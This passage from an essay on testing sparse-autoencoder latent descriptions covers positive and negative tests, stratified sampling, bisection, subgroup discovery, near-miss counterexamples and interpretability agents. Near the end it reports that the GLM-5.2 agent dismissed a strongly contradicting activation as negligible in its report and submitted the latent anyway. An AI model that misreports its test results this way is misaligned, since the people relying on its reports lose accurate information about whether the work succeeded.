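For a unit that is active on 1% of inputs, a positive test is 99 times as likely to reveal an error as a negative one. Latents are rarely active, so positive tests are usually better for them, even before anyone suspects an exception.

A tester can also pick inputs on which the unit is silent and check whether the description marks them. This finds the same errors as positive testing, but more slowly. In the earlier example of 1,000 words, the description "country names" marks 195 words, and 12 of them (6.2%) reveal the omitted exception. The latent is silent on 817 words, and the same 12 make up only 1.5% of those.

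### How language models choose their tests

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a word game for language models. The player is given three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, and has to find the hidden category, in this case "animal". On each turn it states a hypothesis and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the same model gives feedback on whether they fit. The player has up to 20 turns and can guess the category at any point.

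Twelve models played 100 games each. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of games, and GPT-5-Nano found it in 12%. Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often (rank correlation −0.78). Errors in the replies had little effect on success.

This correlation is weak evidence about omitted exceptions, because a rule that omits exceptions is too broad, while the player's first guess in these games is usually too narrow. The three starting items always come from a subcategory, such as vertebrates, so only negative tests can correct that guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that only positive tests can refute a hypothesis that is too broad, but they didn't build games around that case. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, which could slow it down in a game about exceptions.

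Models also failed for reasons unrelated to this choice. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat had at some point proposed a rule about the form of the words, such as their first letter or number of vowels, rather than their meaning.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found a similar pattern with number triples, where the hidden rules were also generally broad. They then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. The "Dual-Goal" prompt asks for two rules, one for triples labelled DAX and one for the rest, labelled MED. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property.

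For the six models that reasoned before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. For the five that didn't, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Success must also depend on something besides making fewer positive tests, because turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though the model then made a larger share of positive tests.

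Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on test turns written under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The trained models were not given that prompt again, but they did better on a different puzzle, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine.

No published study has tested either remedy on rules with omitted exceptions, but both could plausibly help. For the capital function, a Dual-Goal prompt would ask for two rules, one for countries where the function returns a capital and one for countries where it returns "undefined". The model would then have to explain a stray "undefined" instead of ignoring it. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment in which people given the two labels made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet solved Wason's task more often, because they made positive tests of both rules. Think-in-Opposites might lead a model that has tried France to try a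 country in the southern hemisphere next. That would still be a positive test, because "returns the capital" covers every country, but it would check a part of the domain the model had not yet tried.

### Covering the domain evenly

Stratified testing divides the domain into groups and tests each one. Testing one country from each of six continents is certain to expose the capital function's exception for South America, while six countries chosen at random would include a South American one only 32% of the time.

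The advantage depends on choosing the right groups. If the function failed instead for the 11 countries whose names begin with T, testing one country per continent would catch this about 30% of the time, no better than testing six random countries. But a tester can cover several groupings with the same tests. Country names begin with 24 different letters, so 24 countries with different initials, chosen to include every continent, would catch an exception for any one letter or any one continent. These tests could still miss an exception for a combination, such as South American countries beginning with P.

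One test per group is enough only if the function fails throughout the group. In the version of the function that returns Santiago for Chile, a tester who chose Chile would see nothing wrong. Testing a second country from each continent would remove that risk.

When inputs are numbers, a tester can use evenly spaced points. The numeric functions in FIND have a domain from −128 to 128, and their shortest finite corrupted intervals are 5 long. Testing −128, −123, −118 and so on up to 127 takes 52 tests, and any interval in the domain that is at least 5 long must contain one of these points. If a tester picks n points at random instead, they all miss an interval of length 5 with probability (1 − 5/256)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes 152 points.

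Once a test turns up a corrupted output, bisection finds where the corrupted interval begins and ends. If the outputs at 7 and 17 are normal and the output at 12 is corrupted, bisecting between 7 and 12 finds the start of the interval, and bisecting between 12 and 17 finds the end.

1. The lower end is between 7 and 12, so test the midpoint, 9.5.
2. If 9.5 is corrupted, the end is between 7 and 9.5. If it is normal, the end is between 9.5 and 12.
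3. Repeat with the new midpoint. Each test halves the gap, so six tests locate the end to within 0.1.
4. Do the same between 12 and 17 for the upper end.

The complete search takes 64 tests, fewer than half the number random testing needs just to find the interval. It works only if the tester can recognise a corrupted output.

A regular grid can also miss exceptions that repeat at regular intervals. The 52 points above include no multiple of 5, so they would miss every failure of a function that fails only at those values. Choosing one random point in each stretch of 2.5 avoids this problem. Any interval 5 long contains at least one complete stretch, so the guarantee still holds, but the number of tests rises to 103.

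Grids become impractical for inputs with many properties. Ten properties with ten ranges each give ten billion combinations, and a paragraph of text has far more than ten properties that might matter.

### Working out the group from its failures

When nobody knows the right groups in advance, a tester can look for what the failures have in common. Even a single failure suggests groups to test. If the capital function fails for Peru, the reason might be Peru's continent, language or first letter. Brazil shares only the continent, Mexico only the language and Poland only the first letter. If Brazil fails and the other two don't, these three tests suggest that the function fails for South American countries.

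With many failures, a program can do this systematically. Statisticians call the search for describable groups with unusual outcomes subgroup discovery. Machine-learning researchers use the name slice discovery when the unusual outcome is a high error rate. One simple version works as follows:

1. Run the function on a large set of inputs and record where the description is wrong.
2. Set half of the inputs aside.
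3. In the other half, form a group for every value of every recorded attribute, such as "in Asia" or "Spanish-speaking", and give each group a score.
4. Keep the ten highest-scoring groups, add a second condition to each in every possible way, and score the results. Continue until no extra condition raises the highest score.
5. Check the best groups on the inputs set aside in step 2.

A common score multiplies the share of inputs in the group by how far the group's failure rate exceeds the overall rate:

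(n_S / n) × (r_S − r)

Here n_S is the number of inputs in the group, n is the total, and r_S and r are the two failure rates. The first factor keeps tiny groups from winning by luck. For the capital function, tested on all 195 countries, the scores are:

| Group | Countries | Failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In South America | 12 | 100% | 0.058 |
| In the Americas | 35 | 34% | 0.050 |
| In South America and Spanish-speaking | 9 | 100% | 0.043 |
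| Spanish-speaking | 20 | 45% | 0.040 |
| Name begins with V | 4 | 25% | 0.004 |

"In South America" is the best description because it covers every failure and no other cases. The FOLD algorithm does something similar when it swaps the positive and negative labels and learns a rule for the cases its default rule gets wrong.

Text doesn't come with columns of attributes, so a program has to form the groups some other way. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) grouped prompts by how similar the model's activations on them were, then looked for latents that were more active in one group than in the rest. To search for exceptions, a tester could group prompts the same way and look for groups in which a description often fails. A language model could then propose what the prompts in each of those groups have in common.

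Searching many groups produces false discoveries. If a program compares 1,000 groups and accepts every difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it will accept about 50 groups even when all failures are noise. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando faced the same problem with thousands of latents and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

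kq/m

It then accepts the first k results. With q set to 5%, on average no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false. They also required a minimum difference, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large sample.

Tests of overlapping groups, such as "in South America" and "Spanish-speaking", can depend on each other, and the standard guarantee for this procedure doesn't cover every kind of dependence. Testers may also keep adding inputs until some group looks bad, which makes false discoveries more likely. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses a method that allows for both problems when testing whether latents affect a model's output. For each latent, the method keeps a running measure of the evidence for an effect. If the latent has no effect, this measure rarely becomes large, however long testing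 continues, so the researcher can stop at any time. A search for exceptions could use the same kind of measure for each group.

Testing on fresh data is a simpler check. Once a tester has settled on "South America", they are testing one group instead of 1,000. If the function failed at random on 6% of countries, the chance that it would fail on three out of three new South American countries is about 1 in 4,600. The new countries must not have been used in the search, because the tester chose the group for the failures already found in it.

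### Near misses

Subgroup discovery needs examples of failures. For a latent, these are texts that fit its description but don't activate it. Random text seldom contains any, and the research group EleutherAI calls randomly sampled counterexamples "a weak signal for precision".

One remedy is to use texts that activate similar latents, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does for its "harder negatives". EleutherAI finds similar latents by comparing decoder directions. A text that activates a similar latent is a near miss only if it also fits the description being tested. This can easily happen because many latents can share the same description (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 2026).

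Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead selected sentences that do not activate the feature but are similar to sentences that do. They report that explanations tend to be too broad, and that these similar sentences are more effective at refuting them. Such a sentence counts against an explanation only if the explanation covers it, which someone still has to judge.

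A language model can also write new test texts from the description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent that Neuronpedia described as responding to instructions for web development. None of the texts written from this description activated the latent, because it responds to the programming language Dart. A description that fails this often should be replaced, since an exception clause would have to cover almost everything.

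Texts written from a description can easily miss a small exception. A language model asked for sentences about countries may mention France and Japan many times before it mentions Suriname. Asking for one sentence per continent, or supplying a complete list of countries, would combine this method with stratified testing.

In early trials of their imitation test, Tian and colleagues also gave the language model a description of the latent. This made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Comparing imitations with texts written from the description can therefore help locate a fault. If the imitations activate the latent and the other texts don't, the description is probably too broad. If neither activates it, the latent itself may have gaps, such as those caused by absorption.

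Two kinds of counterexample can refute a description. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that seemed to respond to reasoning. They used a language model to search for texts that activated the latents without containing reasoning, and for texts that contained reasoning but didn't activate them. None of the latents turned out to be a genuine detector of reasoning.

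### Agents that test their own descriptions

Several recent systems combine these steps in an agent that writes a description, tests it and revises it. To motivate one such agent, the forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a manual check of 50 explanations from a standard tool. 38% were judged to have failed, some because they were too broad or too narrow.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent on GPT-5 that starts with ten texts that strongly activate a latent and writes four hypotheses about it. The agent's instructions suggest considering what might not activate the latent. For each hypothesis, the agent writes a test sentence and measures how strongly it activates the latent. It then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another sentence.

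One latent in Qwen3-4B had the description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". Another latent had a description about locks in multithreaded code. The agent tried "He turned the lock on the door", found that it did not activate the latent, and added to the description that ordinary uses of "lock" have no effect. Both were positive tests of a broad hypothesis, using examples where it seemed likely to fail.

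Han and colleagues compared these descriptions with Neuronpedia's on 120 latents from three models. Their first measure was the share of sentences written from a description that activated the latent to at least half its highest level in the original examples. Averaged over the 12 layers tested, this share rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Their second measure was the correlation between predicted and real activations on other texts that activate the latent, which rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The first measure is closer to precision, so a tester who used only the second would miss much of the improvement. But a description can also score higher on the first measure by becoming too narrow, which is a reason to report both.

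In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score the two kinds of error separately. A language model writes some texts that fit the description, which should activate the latent, and some that fall just outside it, which should not. An omitted exception lowers only the first score. On 100 latents, their agent reached a harmonic mean of the two scores of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. A description passes if both scores are at least 80%, so it can pass even if the latent fails to activate on one in five of the texts that should activate it, and an exception as small as South America would usually go unnoticed.

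Their agent can also insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record the latent's response to each one. If "Peru" were a single token, this would make it easy to spot a latent that didn't respond to it. These short templates can't reveal exceptions that depend on a longer context. Starting from these results instead of published examples, the agent reached 88.5%.

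Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent tests each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched texts that should not. Seven measures are then used to choose the best description, either the original or a revised one. A revised description was chosen for 64% of latents when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take as a sign that the agent was mainly adding missing conditions and narrowing broad labels. But 12 positive tests are few enough to miss a whole category. If they were country names chosen at random, there would be a 47% chance that none was in South America.

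*SAEScientist-Bench* tests whether agents can find the latent, among 131,072 candidates, that best represents a concept such as cats or the Portuguese language. Ten agents made three attempts at each of 20 concepts. Kimi K3 scored highest of the agents overall, at 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding latents that separate texts about the concept from other texts (92.9 for the best agent against 98.9). They did much worse at finding latents that push the model to write about the concept (31.5 against 57.8).

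Running more tests didn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 different texts per concept, compared with Kimi K3's 39, but came seventh. One well-chosen text could be enough to rule out a candidate. Claude Opus 5 had a candidate latent for "cat" that scored 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the latent on "Copycat killer", which scored 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.5. Claude rejected the latent because it was responding to the letters "cat".

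Agents sometimes wrote the right counterexample and then ignored the result. GLM-5.2 was looking for a latent for clinical symptoms and tested its candidate on a patient history that contained no symptoms. The latent's activation was 70.25, but the agent treated this as negligible in its report and submitted the latent. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent for Portuguese and submitted one that had scored 3.81 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on its English translation.

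Testing on texts that the agents had not written revealed further failures. The latents that Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted for Portuguese did not activate on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain, but did activate on an English warranty statement.
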